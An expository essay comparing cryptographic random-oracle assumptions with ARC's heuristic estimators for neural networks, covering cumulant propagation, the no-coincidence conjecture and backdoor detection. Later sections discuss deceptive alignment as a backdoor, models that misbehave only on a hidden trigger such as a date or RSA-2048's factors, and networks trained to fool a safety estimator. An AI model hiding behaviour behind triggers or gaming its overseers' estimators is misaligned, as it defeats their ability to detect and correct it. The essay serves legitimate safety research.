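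Gjøsteen (2025) points out in *Attacks on Fiat-Shamir transformation (Pseudorandom Oracles based on Hash Functions)* that the GKR attack does not affect traditional uses of the transform. In Schnorr signatures, for example, a forger has nowhere to put a copy of the hash function.

Gjøsteen suggests that the transform may be more or less safe for general-purpose proof systems if people choose their circuits independently of the hash function, but isn't certain of this. Gjøsteen also questions how anyone would know that the circuits are independent, and sarcastically implies that not all users of these systems are experts or honest.

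## 2022–2026: Independence assumptions applied to circuits and neural networks

A random oracle proof assumes independence once, for the whole hash function, with no way to correct that assumption later. When cryptographers found circuits that themselves compute the hash function, they had to change the proof systems or the model. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues proposed a method for mathematics and machine learning in which people can correct the independence assumption by supplying arguments.

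### Estimates that arguments can revise

A proof verifier is a program that takes a statement and a proposed proof, and reports whether the statement is true, false or still undecided. A heuristic estimator is a similar program that takes a quantity X and a set of arguments, and always returns a number as its best guess for X, even if the set is empty. A single heuristic argument can't settle a question the way a proof can, so if Alice finds a reason to raise an estimate and Bob finds a reason to lower it, the estimator has to combine both reasons.

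Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have. Its estimate of a constant should be that constant, and its estimate of a sum should be the sum of its estimates of the terms. If it is given a proof that X is at least 0, its estimate of X should not be negative. Irrelevant arguments should not change its estimates, and neither should repeating or reordering arguments. It should apply the presumption of independence whenever no argument relates two quantities. They knew of no estimator with all six properties.

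Even simple estimation rules violate some of these requirements. Suppose an estimator returns the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) always add up to 1, but this estimator assigns 1/2 to each, for a total of 2. The presumption of independence assigns 1/4 to each.

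A valid argument can also make an estimate worse. If A, B and C are each 1 or −1, the default estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1. Someone who selects arguments to mislead can usually succeed. Christiano and colleagues therefore want a good informal argument to have a formal version that keeps the estimate roughly the same no matter what other arguments people add.

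### Why a fixed random model is not enough

Harald Cramér's model of the primes is a counterpart to the random oracle in number theory. It replaces the primes with a random set that includes each integer x > 1 with probability 1/ln x. If a statement is very likely to be true of the random set, that is heuristic evidence that it is also true of the primes.

Christiano and colleagues find such models too narrow. From a sample of conjectures on Wikipedia's pages about unsolved problems in number theory, they estimated that Cramér's model supports about 30%, while they could find a convincing independence argument for more than 75%. Mathematicians also decide informally when the model applies, and usually trust it only for "global" questions about the primes. Bellare and Rogaway similarly trusted random oracle proofs only for schemes that were "independent" of the hash function.

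The model also needs corrections, such as the 30% increase in the estimate for twin primes, and nobody has a general rule for making them. A rule that let people prove any fact about the primes and then consider only the random sets for which that fact is true could justify almost anything. For example, the statement "up to a million, this set either is exactly the primes or contains no twin pairs" is true of the primes, but nearly all the random sets for which it is true contain no twin pairs. The rule would have to allow only relevant facts, which requires a definition of "relevant".

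Other heuristic arguments don't replace the object they study with a random one. For example, one can estimate that some input to SHA-256 has an all-zero digest by working forward through the function's own circuit. Christiano and colleagues chose circuits as a simple setting for developing estimators.

### A circuit with three inputs

Their example has three input bits, z_1, z_2 and z_3, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. We can write it as follows:

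- u = z_1 XOR z_3
- a = u AND (z_1 OR z_2)
- b = u AND (z_2 OR z_3)
- output = a XOR b

Suppose we assume that the inputs to every gate are independent. Then u is 1 with probability 1/2, and each OR gate is 1 with probability 3/4, so a and b are each 1 with probability 3/8. The output is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, which gives

(3/8 × 5/8) + (5/8 × 3/8) = 30/64.

The correct answer is 2/8, or 16/64, because the output is 1 only for the inputs 100 and 001. The estimates for a and b are exact, but the last step introduces an error because a and b share the input u and so tend to be 1 together.

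The probability that the output is 1 equals 3/8 + 3/8 minus twice the probability that a and b are both 1. We can therefore repair the estimate by improving our estimate of that second probability, one relation at a time:

| Relation we take into account | Probability that a and b are both 1 | Estimate for the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9/64 | 30/64 |
| a and b both need u = 1 | 18/64 | 12/64 |
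| The two OR gates share z_2 | 20/64 | 8/64 |
| If u = 1, then z_1 and z_3 can't both be 1 | 16/64 | 16/64 |

Taking the first relation into account removes most of the error. Adding the second, which is equally true, doubles the remaining error from 4/64 to 8/64, and adding the third makes the estimate exact.

An estimator cannot track every correlation in a large circuit, since 1,000 gates have about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples. Christiano and colleagues designed an estimator that accepts advice about which correlations to track. They consider it inadequate because it often returns probabilities below 0 or above 1.

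### Cumulant propagation

Cumulants extend covariances from pairs of quantities to larger groups. The first-order cumulant κ(X) is the average of X, and the second-order cumulant κ(X, Y) is the covariance. The third-order cumulant is whatever remains of the three-way average after the lower orders have made their contribution:

E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X)κ(Y, Z) + κ(Y)κ(X, Z) + κ(Z)κ(X, Y) + κ(X, Y, Z).

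For example, let X and Y be independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, and let Z = XY. All three averages and all three covariances are 0, so an estimator that uses only these will predict that XYZ is 0 on average. But XYZ is always 1, so its average and the joint cumulant κ(X, Y, Z) are both 1.

Cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022, tracks cumulants up to a chosen order K and sets the rest to zero. This generalizes the presumption of independence. Wu and colleagues adapted the method to multilayer perceptrons with random inputs from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve:

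1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has mean 0 and variance 1, and all the other cumulants are exactly 0.
2. Multiply by the first layer's weights. The cumulants of a weighted sum follow exactly from those of its terms.
3. Apply the activation function, such as ReLU. The method approximates it with a polynomial that fits well over the range of values each unit is likely to have, then estimates the cumulants of the result and drops the small contributions.
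4. Repeat for each layer, and return the first-order cumulants of the output.

With K = 2, this roughly amounts to assuming that each layer's values are jointly Gaussian, because the higher cumulants of a Gaussian are all zero. This is a good first approximation for a wide network with random weights. With n units in each layer, the covariance between two different units is typically around 1/√n, or 1/16 for n = 256.

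But a unit is never independent of itself. Its variance doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, and cumulants in which the same unit appears more than once are typically larger than others of the same order. Wu and colleagues treat these cumulants separately, and for odd K they also track one extra number that summarizes certain cumulants of the next order. With both adjustments, the method's mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K. When they removed both, the error stopped falling with width. Assuming independence for everything above order K would therefore not have been enough, and they found the adjustments by working out which neglected relations mattered.

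### Competing with random sampling

The obvious way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on N random inputs and take the mean. This method has a mean squared error of σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of the output, and requires no understanding of the network. In 2025 ARC adopted sampling as the benchmark for its methods.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* sets out the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as sampling in roughly the same computing time. The estimator receives an explanation of the network's structure, which may be about as long as the network's list of weights. The same explanation has to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that it cannot simply contain the answer.

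ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but gives an example. Suppose a network takes n bits as input, and a rough analysis of its structure predicts an average output of 0. An estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as about 1, but a mechanistic estimator would return 100/2^n, correcting the prediction only for the 100 inputs it ran, because it has no structural evidence that the other inputs behave the same way. If the output really is always 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, and the estimator may return 1 only once it has that explanation.

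The main motivation is to estimate the probability of rare catastrophes. Suppose a detector classifies a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, a catastrophe has probability 10^−18. Estimating this by sampling catastrophes directly would take around 10^18 runs, while estimating the three conditions separately would take about 3 million. But if the conditions always occur together, the true probability is 10^−6, a trillion times higher. Estimating them separately therefore works only if we know the model's structure well enough to justify multiplying the probabilities.

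### Wide random networks

Wu and colleagues achieved ARC's goal in May 2026 for wide multilayer perceptrons with random weights. They draw every weight independently from a Gaussian with variance 2/n, a standard way to initialize a network before training. The algorithm reads the weights of one network and estimates its average output over Gaussian inputs. They compare the estimate with the true average and repeat this for other random networks.

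One run through a network of fixed depth and width n takes about n² operations, so sampling needs about n²/ε² operations to reach a mean squared error of ε². They proved that their best method needs only about n/ε², which makes it faster by a factor of n. The proof requires an error target of at most about 1/n² and polynomial activation functions. This excludes ReLU, though they believe they could extend the proof to it with more work.

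They used ReLU in their main experiments, with networks of up to 256 units per layer and up to 12 hidden layers. To estimate the true averages reliably, they ran each network on 2^34 (about 17 billion) inputs. At width 256 with 4 hidden layers, their best algorithms beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computing budget, and in some cases reached the same error with less than 1/100 of the arithmetic operations.

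Depth reduces this advantage. At width 256, the faster versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and 10 to 100 with 4. With 8 hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows like (L/n)^K for L hidden layers, so a deeper network would also have to be wider to keep the error small. These comparisons count operations rather than running time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms are often slower than sampling in practice, because the center has not seriously tried to optimize them for real hardware.

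The results for rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a unit's value exceeds 3, and estimated how often it does. With the same amount of arithmetic as their method, sampling could run 5,695 inputs. A sample that small will probably contain no events with a probability of one in a million, and for probabilities below about 1 in 5,695, sampling does worse than always guessing zero. Their method had a relative error of under 30% for probabilities of about 2 in a million, 100 times smaller than that limit. It was more accurate than sampling and three other methods down to probabilities of about 2 in 100 million.

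This is direct evidence that an estimate based on limited correlations can predict events that nobody has observed. But the theorem guarantees a small error only on average over random weights. If the mean squared error is ε², up to 1% of networks can have a squared error above 100ε², and someone choosing the weights could pick one of those networks. Wu and colleagues list both adversarially chosen and trained networks as open problems.

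Training selects weights too, by repeatedly adjusting them to improve the network's performance. This can make particular high-order correlations important, and an estimator that sets them to zero will miss their effect. ARC hopes to give the estimator advice about which correlations to track, and to update this advice after each training step. This can work only if short enough explanations exist and someone can find them.

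### Do surprising properties always have explanations?

The Alignment Research Center's reason for thinking that explanations exist resembles a common attitude among mathematicians. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would look for a reason, because the excess would be far too large to arise by chance. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle, under which every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. The center's 2025 paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned the principle into a formal conjecture about circuits.

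The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can be run backwards. Such a circuit maps 3n-bit strings to 3n-bit strings and never gives two inputs the same output. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros has an output ending in n zeros.

To estimate how often this happens, ARC treats a random reversible circuit as a random permutation of the strings. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, since the other 2n bits can be anything. Each has an output that ends in n zeros with probability about 2^−n. If we treat these events as independent, they all fail to happen with probability

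(1 − 2^−n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

This is the same calculation as for the all-zero digest of SHA-256, except that the expected number of hits is 2^n instead of 1. For n = 10, the probability of no hits is already about 10^−445.

Some circuits nevertheless have property P. A circuit that flips every bit, for example, maps every input ending in n zeros to an output ending in n ones. ARC suggests a random circuit with n² layers of n gates, where each gate permutes the values of three bits. For n = 20, there are fewer than 2^232,000 such circuits, and the probability that a random permutation has property P is about e^(−2^20), or about 2^−1,512,775. If each circuit were a random permutation, the expected number with property P would be less than 2^−1,280,000. Any of these circuits that do have the property must therefore have it because of their structure rather than by chance.

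ARC conjectures that a polynomial-time verifier can recognise this structure if it receives a suitable explanation, a string of polynomial length. The verifier must meet two conditions:

1. For every circuit with property P, some explanation makes the verifier accept.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no explanation makes it accept.

The counting argument shows that exceptions have structure, but not that the structure has a short explanation that one efficient verifier can check. ARC relies on the no-coincidence principle again for this second claim. It would consider a structure that needed a description much longer than the circuit to be another outrageous coincidence.

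The second condition allows mistakes because some explanations give the property a substantial probability without guaranteeing it. Suppose a circuit copies its first n bits unchanged and has no apparent pattern in the rest. Only the other 2n bits matter, so there are 2^n relevant cases, each with a hit probability of 2^−n, and the circuit has property P with probability about 1/e. The verifier must accept every circuit that has the property, so it must accept this kind of explanation even when the property is false.

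Without this allowance, the conjecture would be far stronger. We can turn any ordinary circuit C, which takes an n-bit input x and outputs 0 or 1, into a reversible circuit on three n-bit strings x, y and z. The new circuit leaves all three strings unchanged if C(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if C(x) = 0. An input with z = 0 therefore gives an output ending in n zeros exactly when C(x) = 1, so the new circuit has property P if and only if C is unsatisfiable, meaning that no input makes it output 1. (A footnote in ARC's post mistakenly says "satisfiable" here.) A verifier that never made errors would therefore give short, checkable proofs that circuits are unsatisfiable. Such proofs would imply NP = coNP, which means that if solutions to a problem are easy to check, there is also an easily checked proof whenever no solution exists. Most complexity theorists doubt this.

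The conjecture will be hard to prove or refute. If NP = coNP, a perfect verifier exists, and the conjecture is true as long as property P is rare. A refutation would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP. ARC thinks a proof may be impossible, because it would have to rule out every circuit that has the property by pure chance.

The choice of random model also matters. ARC first considered circuits that output a single bit and treated "always outputs 1" as the surprising property. But most deep random circuits of this kind compute constant functions, so the property isn't surprising, and a verifier could test it by running a few inputs. ARC switched to reversible circuits because they appear to behave like random permutations. Jacob Hilton of ARC has written that if more than a tiny fraction of reversible circuits had property P, ARC would probably have to abandon the conjecture.

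Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for neural networks that could replace the reversible circuits. They asked when a wide, deep network with random weights gives nearly independent outputs on different inputs. They found that this happens only if the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on Gaussian inputs. ReLU's average is positive because its output is never negative. If two inputs are uncorrelated, their correlation rises to about 0.32 after one ReLU layer and 0.49 after two, and approaches 1 as the network gets deeper. Subtracting about 0.4 from every ReLU output makes the correlation shrink towards zero instead.

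So a small change to one component determines whether a random function is a reasonable model of the network. Dunbar and Aaronson's calculation ignores some effects of finite width. The independence they find is over the choice of weights, whereas Wu and colleagues fix the weights and average over inputs, which is why they could still use plain ReLU. For the conjecture, Dunbar and Aaronson propose using networks that pass their test. The surprising property is that no input in a given set produces an output whose numbers are all negative. They think that if the conjecture is false, incomprehensible circuits may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models.

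### Finding explanations for trained networks

Even if every trained network has a good explanation, someone still has to find it. ARC hopes to build the explanation during training, in about the time training takes. In 2025 it reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained. Cumulant propagation doesn't work there, because the most important cumulants may not be the low-order ones.

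The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* describes how hard the problem is even for tiny trained models. One family of models finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a model with 10 parameters and lists of two numbers, researchers worked out from the weights that it makes about one error in 13,000, a rate it would take tens of thousands of runs to establish by sampling. For a model with 32 parameters, they roughly matched sampling. They have not matched it for a model with 432 parameters, which handles lists of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They identified what several of its units do, such as keeping track of the largest number so far, but most of the other units have dense connections that they couldn't untangle.

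ARC would consider matching sampling on that model a major breakthrough. The random networks of width 256 with 4 hidden layers have 327,680 weights each, so the difficulty doesn't come from size alone. Random weights allow the estimator to ignore most correlations, but in a trained network it has to identify which ones matter.

In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, says he thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. He gives less than even odds that finding these explanations for neural networks is not much harder than training the networks. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete at about 10%, and thinks that if the approach fails, ARC may well find out within 6 to 12 months.

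## What the cryptographic record implies for independence assumptions about networks

Little published work compares ARC's estimates with random oracle proofs. The closest is *steelmanning heuristic arguments* by Dmitry Vaintrob, who spent about three months at ARC as an intern. Vaintrob describes explanations that treat part of a circuit as a random hash function, so that it outputs 100 zeros with probability 2^−100. Vaintrob expects that any very ambitious claim that everything in a circuit happens for a reason will fail, because cryptography can hide the reason or because some true statements have no proof. But mathematicians face the same limits and still solve realistic problems, so Vaintrob thinks the idea may be useful for AI. Vaintrob doesn't discuss schemes that fail with every hash function, so most of the comparison is inference.

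### From most objects to one object

A random oracle proof shows that each efficient attacker fails against almost every function, but not that any particular function resists every efficient attacker. For example, finding two inputs with the same output takes about 2^128 queries if the function is random and has 256-bit outputs. But such a pair exists for every hash function that shortens its inputs, and a two-line program that prints the pair is an efficient attacker. This program exists for SHA-256, although nobody knows how to write it. In *How to Simulate Random Oracles with Auxiliary Input*, Dodis, Jain and colleagues call the random oracle model overly optimistic about attackers that start with information about the function, as this program does. In 2007 Unruh proposed a version of the model that gives attackers some of this information in advance.

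ARC's theorem about wide networks has a similar limit, because it bounds the average error over random weights. A network with 327,680 weights of 16 bits each has 2^5,242,880 possible settings. An estimator that failed on only one setting in 2^1,000 would still fail on 2^5,241,880 of them, and the theorem doesn't show whether training leads to one of those.

ARC's estimators have one clear advantage here, which is that they use the network's weights and so can give different answers for different networks. The proof for full domain hash signatures never uses the hash function's code, so it gives the same answer for SHA-256 and MD5. ARC's estimators rely on randomness mainly to justify ignoring the correlations they don't track, so unusual weights are a problem only if they make some of those correlations large.

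### Structure that training creates

SHA-256's designers tried to remove every pattern that an attacker could use. Training a network instead creates patterns, because it adjusts all the weights together to improve performance, and units that respond to related features of the input tend to activate together.

Suppose a network does something harmful only when 20 particular units all fire, and each unit fires on half of all inputs. If the units are independent, they all fire with probability 2^−20, or about one in a million. But if all 20 respond to the same feature, such as whether the input is in English, they fire together half the time, which is 524,288 times as often as the independence assumption predicts.

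An estimator that tracks covariances would correct this mistake, since the covariance between any two of these units is 1/4 instead of 0. Other relations are harder to detect. For example, four independent fair bits form 15 nonempty groups, and each of 15 units could fire when the XOR of its group is 0. Any two of these units are exactly independent, so every covariance is zero. But all 15 fire whenever the four bits are all 0, which happens one time in 16. Assuming independence gives an estimate of one in 32,768, which is too low by a factor of 2,048. Correcting it requires looking at groups of three units, and only 35 of the 455 groups of three show any relation.

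Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested an independence assumption on trained language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025). The models were small, with one to four layers and around a million parameters (Hilton, *Low probability estimation*, 2025). The task was to estimate how often a model would choose a particular next word, or piece of a word, on random inputs. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method was limited to the computing needed for about 100,000 runs of the model.

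Wu and Hilton first fitted a bell curve to the scores from which the model picks its next word, but it described the rare extremes badly. They did better by splitting each set of scores into two parts and assuming that the parts were independent. They could then combine every first part with every second part, so 1,000 runs gave a million combinations. This was more accurate than ordinary sampling, so the independence assumption was useful on trained models. Importance sampling, which doesn't need that assumption, was more accurate still. It samples more of the inputs that make the rare word likely, then corrects for the resulting bias. This was a limited test of ARC's approach, because the splitting method used only the model's last layer.

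Random oracle proofs have a good record with hash functions, whose designers try to remove exploitable structure. Nobody tries to remove structure from a trained network, which would be useless without it, so that record is weak evidence for independence assumptions about networks.

### What happens after someone finds a mistake

A heuristic estimator can take a newly discovered attack into account as another argument, but a random oracle proof cannot incorporate it.

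The attack that Khovratovich and colleagues found on the GKR proof system shows how this could work. In the example with a field of 97 elements, the false claim passes with probability 1/97 if we assume that the verifier's challenge is independent of the circuit's output. The estimate rises to 1 once someone points out that the circuit computes its output by hashing the same values as the verifier, with the same function. That explanation is one sentence long, and anyone can check it against the circuit. The 1998 signature scheme has an equally short explanation, which is that the message contains the hash function's code.

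These examples fit ARC's belief that surprising behaviour has short explanations. But cryptographers constructed them on purpose, so they knew from the start why each one worked. A failure that arises by itself during training might have a much longer explanation, and nobody would know it in advance. The estimate stays wrong until someone finds the explanation. An estimator in 2024 would have returned 1/97 for the GKR example unless someone had already thought of the attack.

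ARC accepts that its default assumptions can be badly wrong. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher's personal account of the plan, gives an example from number theory. To estimate what fraction of the numbers below 2^30 have an even number of prime factors, we could assume that half of them do and that different numbers are unrelated. If this estimate turns out to be terrible, ARC expects there to be an argument that explains the failure and that someone could give to the estimator as advice. But the researcher admits that ARC has no complete list of the kinds of structure such advice might describe, no good way to encode them, and no full account of how an estimator should use them.

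Vaintrob also objects that once we have chosen a random model for part of a circuit, the claim that two bits are independent in that model is an ordinary mathematical statement, which someone has to prove for that circuit. A rule that lets people revise independence assumptions doesn't specify which ones to start with.

### Two disguised copies of one function

Obfuscation can make a short explanation very hard to find. Suppose a program contains two separately obfuscated copies of a function that outputs 0 and 1 equally often, and the program reports whether the copies agree. They always do, but an estimator that treats them as independent will predict agreement half the time.

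Sampling works much better here. If the copies were unrelated, they would agree on 20 random inputs in a row with probability only 2^−20. But ARC's rules don't allow a mechanistic estimator to assume that other inputs will behave the same way. It needs an explanation, and the original program and the random bits the obfuscator used for each copy provide a short one. Anyone who has these can rerun the obfuscator and check that it produces the same two programs, but there may be no feasible way to find them from the finished code alone. So the principle that every coincidence has a reason can be true here without helping the person making the estimate.

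Something similar may happen with the reversible circuits in ARC's no-coincidence conjecture. Running such a circuit and then undoing its gates in reverse order recovers the original input, so the combined circuit computes the identity. A random permutation of all 10-bit strings is the identity with probability about 10^−2,640, but here the explanation is obvious because the second half mirrors the first. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues, in *Towards general-purpose program obfuscation via local mixing*, conjecture that if we choose a long circuit at random from all those of a given length that compute the identity, any fairly short stretch of it looks like a random circuit. If they are right, a circuit can have an astronomically unlikely property that isn't visible in any small part of it.

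### A backdoor that no efficient test can detect

A backdoor is a change that makes a program misbehave on a secret trigger and behave normally almost everywhere else. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study backdoors through a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a function f that outputs 0 or 1, and a distribution of inputs.
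2. A random draw from this distribution determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker writes a second function f*, which must differ from f at x* but may differ on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to decide which. The defender can read all the code.

The defender can win half the time by guessing. The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose it, they would pick any two similar functions and an input on which the two differ, and the defender could not tell which function was the original.

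A defender with unlimited time can usually win if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many examples are needed to learn functions of that kind. For neural networks, d is roughly comparable to the number of parameters. The defender trains several new models on small samples of the function's outputs and takes a vote of their predictions on the given input. The samples probably contain no inputs where f and f* differ, so the vote predicts what f would have output. If the function's output differs from the vote, the defender reports a backdoor.

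If indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist, an attacker can defeat every efficient defender with ordinary circuits. The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look like coin flips to anyone who doesn't have its secret key K. The attacker must also be able to "puncture" the key at x*, which means producing a modified key that gives every output except the one at x* and reveals nothing about that one. Then f is an obfuscated program containing K, and f* is an obfuscated program containing the punctured key and the wrong answer for x*.

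The defender would have to know the right answer at x* to recognise f*. To anyone holding only the punctured key, that answer looks like a random bit, and obfuscation hides whether the program contains the full key or the punctured one. An efficient defender therefore wins with probability only negligibly above 1/2.

Some defences for simpler programs use how the program computes its answer. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If a tree has 1,000 leaves, the probability that it reads 30 or more bits on a random input is at most 1,000/2^30, or about one in a million. To change the answer at the trigger and on only a tiny fraction of inputs overall, the attacker needs the trigger to follow a very long path in either the original tree or the altered one. A random trigger rarely follows such a path in the original tree, so the defender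 can flag inputs that take unusually long paths.

The same idea can fail for logical formulas. A defender might look for gates that receive unusual combinations of inputs, but Thomas Read found a family of formulas that evades this test. With four input bits, the formula is

((x_1 OR (x_4 AND x_2)) AND x_2 OR (x_4 AND x_3)) AND x_3.

The formula gives the same answer as "x_3 AND x_4" on every input except 1110. The version with n bits is wrong on only one of its 2^n inputs, yet on random inputs every gate receives each combination of values at least one time in eight. The intermediate results are often 1 because x_n is 1. On the trigger, x_n is 0, and they are 1 only because all the other bits are 1. A gate receives the same values in both cases. Multiplying out the brackets produces a term that is 1 only when the first n − 1 bits are all 1, which is obviously rare, so the defence might work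 if someone rewrote the formula this way first.

Christiano and colleagues also use a random oracle, to show that defending against backdoors can be easier than learning. They consider 2^n functions, each with its own random outputs. Any two almost certainly differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* close to f. They only conjecture that a pseudorandom function could replace the oracle, because two different keys might produce nearly the same function. Their approach is more careful than the old random oracle method because they identify the property the real function would need and leave open whether such a function exists.

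### Watching the structure form

ARC is interested in backdoors because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system will behave well during training so that it can misbehave later. In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the training process takes the place of the attacker. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce an obfuscated program with a punctured key. It finds informal obfuscation much more plausible, because people already struggle to understand most trained networks. According to the 2026 post on ARC's plans, the usual kind of analysis "would be hopeless in the worst case" if someone obfuscated a model's weights adversarially.

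ARC's answer is to watch the structure form during training. In the backdoor game, a defender who had the key K could easily win by computing the right answer at x*. ARC hopes that a record of training can serve the same purpose as K. Whenever the network learned a new fact, the estimator would receive that fact as advice. Similarly, anyone who had watched the obfuscator produce the two disguised copies would know that both came from the same program.

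The analogy with the key is encouraging but incomplete. K is short and gives the right answer directly, but a record of training is enormous, and ARC has yet to show how to extract the equivalent of a key from it. Training might also build the same function in two places through many thousands of small changes, none of which would reveal the connection by itself.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, has a more practical objection. An AI company might want to keep building on a model it trained years earlier, and ARC would have missed the period when most of the model's structure formed. As Matolcsi understands ARC's position, this could make the plan unworkable, and ARC might need to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

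Matolcsi's main objection is about what needs an explanation. If a language model completes "Barack" with "Obama", the explanation lies in world history, so an estimator has to accept this as a fact about the data. But if the estimator also accepted "the model behaves well when asked to" as a given, that would defeat the purpose, because deception could be the reason. Trying to explain everything is also dangerous. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory that connects them. A search for the best explanation might use all its resources rediscovering gravity and never reach the parts that matter for safety.

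In 2026 an ARC researcher replied that the plan had changed. ARC now wants to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system and to accept facts without explanation only if they concern the outside data, preferably simple facts. The connection between "Barack" and "Obama" is simple, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for an explanation of about the same size. The reply addresses much of Matolcsi's objection in principle, but the researcher acknowledged that the change also makes the plan look much more ambitious.

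Matolcsi also doubts that short explanations always exist. The Hadamard conjecture, which concerns square grids of 1s and −1s, is simple to state, and most mathematicians expect it to be true. ARC's researchers looked for a simple argument in its favour and couldn't find one, so they more or less have to believe that either the conjecture is false or everyone has missed a simple reason it is true. Matolcsi thinks the full plan has almost no chance of success, while people at ARC usually put the chance at 10–20%.

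### Training against the estimator

ARC wants to reduce the risk of a catastrophe as well as estimate it. The 2026 post describes a final step in which developers train the model to lower that estimate. The GKR attack worked because the cheater knew the hash function while writing the circuit. Similarly, the training process in ARC's plan would have access to the estimator while adjusting the weights.

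A network could lower its estimated probability of harm without becoming safer. Suppose one unit triggers a harmful action and fires on half of all inputs, so the estimate is 1/2. If the network instead has 20 copies of this unit and acts only when they all fire, it behaves exactly the same, but an estimator that assumes the copies fire independently returns 2^−20.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, improves a network through many small changes to its weights. It could plausibly find this trick, because each extra copy halves the estimate, so every step helps. It is much less likely to find an attack like the one on GKR. A circuit that computes most of SHA-256 correctly still gets the wrong challenge, so a partly finished attack is no better than none, and small changes toward it bring no improvement. This is a good reason to think that the most extreme cryptographic failures won't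 appear in trained networks by accident.

Tracking covariances would expose the 20 copies, but it would also change what training rewards. An arrangement like the 15 XOR units has no covariances to detect, and networks can learn XORs of a few bits. In general, training against an estimator favours harmful behaviour that depends on relations the estimator doesn't track. Matolcsi has a similar worry and argues that the estimates would need to be very reliable before anyone could safely train against them.

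ARC's 2026 post addresses this danger by allowing sampling to learn about the outside world but not about the model, because training may have optimized the model's parameters to fool us, while nobody has optimized nature in this way. ARC also plans to update the estimator's advice throughout training, so the advice could identify new copies as they appear. Cryptographers partly protect against attackers who prepare in advance by hashing each input together with a fresh random value. A rough equivalent would be to check the finished network with a second estimator that wasn't used in training. This would help only if the two estimators ignored different correlations.

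### When one failure is enough

An estimator can have a tiny average error and still be useless for rare events. If a catastrophe has probability 10^−9, an estimator that always returns zero has a squared error of only 10^−18. Wu and Hilton therefore scored their methods with a measure more sensitive to errors in very small probabilities.

Such errors matter when a model is used at large scale. If a model handles a billion inputs a day and the estimated probability of a catastrophe is 10^−15 per input, we would expect one catastrophe in about 2,700 years. If that estimate is too low by the same factor as in the example with 20 units, we would expect one every two days.

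The probability can also change after testing. Hilton imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could give it newspapers with false dates, but an intelligent model might notice other details that don't fit. Hilton suggests randomizing the details, such as the name of the president, so that some combination would probably convince the model. The estimator might detect the risk without finding that combination, by identifying three units that each check one detail and that would make the model misbehave if they all fired.

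This could help even if the trigger is an input whose hash begins with a long string of zeros. Testers can't feasibly find such an input, but Hilton thinks they might be able to describe the set of such inputs to an estimator without producing an example.

Matolcsi gives a harder case, from Christiano, in which a model behaves well until someone shows it the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Any distribution of inputs that testers could write down today would give those factors an astronomically small probability. Even a perfect estimate of the chance that the model misbehaves would be so close to zero that training against it would have no effect. ARC accepts that it would need a more sophisticated method for such cases.

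Correlations in the inputs also cause problems. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and testers find each of these qualities in 2 of 10,000 prompts. If the qualities are independent, the probability of all three is 8 × 10^−12. But people who write unkind prompts may also tend to write untrue ones, and nobody can learn how strong this tendency is by studying the model's weights. ARC holds that the estimate only needs to capture such correlations as well as the model itself does. Matolcsi says that after a year at ARC it was still unclear what this meant.

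### The optimistic and the sceptical reading

An optimist can point out that every scheme known to fail with all hash functions depends on someone putting the function's code, or something equivalent, in the right place. Gradient descent has no obvious way to do this. Unlike random oracle proofs, ARC's estimators use the details of the actual object and can take new arguments into account. If researchers can watch training, they will also have information that cryptographers assume a defender lacks. The estimates don't have to be perfect to be useful. Random oracle proofs never guaranteed security with real hash functions, but they helped designers reject many bad schemes, and an estimator that exposed some dangerous models would be similarly valuable.

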